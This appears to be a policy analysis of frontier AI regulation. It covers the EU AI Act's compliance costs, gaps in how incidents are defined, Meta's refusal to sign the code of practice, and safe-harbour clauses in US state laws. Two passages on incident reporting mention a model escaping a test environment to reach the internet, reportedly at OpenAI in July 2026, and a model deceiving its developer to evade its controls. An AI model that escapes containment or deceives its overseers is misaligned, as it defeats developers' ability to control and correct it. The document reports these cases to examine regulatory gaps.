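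Preparing early for the high-risk rules lost companies money. Renda and colleagues estimate that a quality management system costs €71,400 a year to maintain, so a company that had one ready in August 2026 will spend about €95,000 maintaining it before the first new deadline. A competitor that held off in the hope of a delay saved that sum and postponed the much larger set-up cost. Early preparation still has some value, since customers may ask for evidence of quality and the rules may yet take effect. But a company that has seen the EU move a deadline six days beforehand has less reason to prepare early next time. Hermwille makes the same complaint about carbon pricing.

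Frontier developers that prepared early for the general-purpose duties had no such regret, because their deadline did not change. They also had a year of dealing with the AI Office before it could fine them.

### Incidents in a model and incidents in a system

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that leads to certain harms, such as a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A model is only one part of a system, and the company that adds the other parts, such as a user interface, is often a customer of the model's developer.

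Suppose a hospital buys an advice tool from a start-up that built it on a frontier model, and a patient dies because of the tool's bad advice. The tool is a system and the death is a listed harm, so the incident fits the definition. But the model's developer may not hear about the incident, or may believe the start-up's changes caused the error.

Now suppose a model breaks out of a test environment inside the developer's own offices and reaches the internet, as OpenAI said its models did in July 2026. Regulators would learn far more about the model from this. But the developer could argue that no serious incident has occurred, because nobody has built a product from the model and perhaps nobody has been harmed.

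The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, narrows this gap. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of a model's weights, within five days. They must also tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to the developer. A developer that has not signed can still rely on the Act's narrower definition.

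California's definition begins with the model but also has gaps. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt. After an escape like the one in July, a developer therefore has 15 days to decide whether the model used deception or only took advantage of an existing gap in its controls.

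### Signing the code, refusing it, and staying out of Europe

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

Having refused to sign the code, Meta still has to show the authorities that it complies with the Act by other "adequate" means, and nobody has published a list of those. A signatory at least knows which steps the AI Office has accepted in principle. Signing would therefore have reduced Meta's uncertainty, so its second complaint, that the code demands too much, probably explains more of its refusal. Both complaints make sense together if Meta feared that officials would hold it to broad promises the Act did not require. In either case, one of the world's richest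 companies preferred an uncertain duty to a clearer and stricter one, a choice that a company with good lawyers might make.

The best-documented delays of AI products in Europe happened before the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It brought them to European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold a model that handles images as well as text because European regulation was unpredictable. Its dispute was with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' data.

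These delays are evidence that even wealthy companies hold back releases when the law is unclear, since Google, Apple and Meta could afford any legal advice they wanted and still changed their plans. But the delays aren't evidence about AI safety law in particular, and some of the delay might have happened under clear rules. A plain ban on training with Europeans' posts, for example, would also have kept Meta's model out of Europe.

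Meta's decision affected firms that had no dispute with anyone. It released the models under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU, though Europeans could use products that other firms had built with them. A start-up in Paris that had planned to build on Meta's free model had to find another, while a competitor in London did not.

### Codes, guidance and safe harbours

The EU's code reduces ambiguity mainly by giving numbers and examples for words such as "adequate". It recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. It also calls for developers to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. Developers can plan around these figures, but the hardest question remains open, because signatories must define "acceptable" risk themselves and explain to the AI Office why a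 model's risks meet that definition.

Guidance works best on questions of who the law covers. A company that customises a general-purpose model, for example, needs to know whether it counts as the developer of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rule of thumb that it does if the customising takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵, which few start-ups could afford. The guidance therefore spared thousands of small companies a legal question, at almost no risk to the public.

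A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company that follows a stated practice, and the state laws contain something close to one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can recognise federal requirements that are at least roughly as strict as its own. The state then treats a developer that chooses to follow the federal requirements as having complied with the state's. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, while in Illinois it also covers frameworks and audits.

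If Congress acted, these clauses would reduce the cost of the rule change by saving developers from doing the same work twice. They also give state officials wide discretion over which federal rules qualify. A developer cannot rely on the clauses until the federal government has adopted suitable rules and a state has approved those rules. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

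A safe harbour can also favour established companies. Under the European code, a signatory may skip outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. An established developer can usually compare a new model with its own previous release, for which it has all the test results. A company launching its first frontier model has no previous release to use and may know too little about a rival's model to make the comparison. It will therefore more often have to find evaluators and give them their 20 days.
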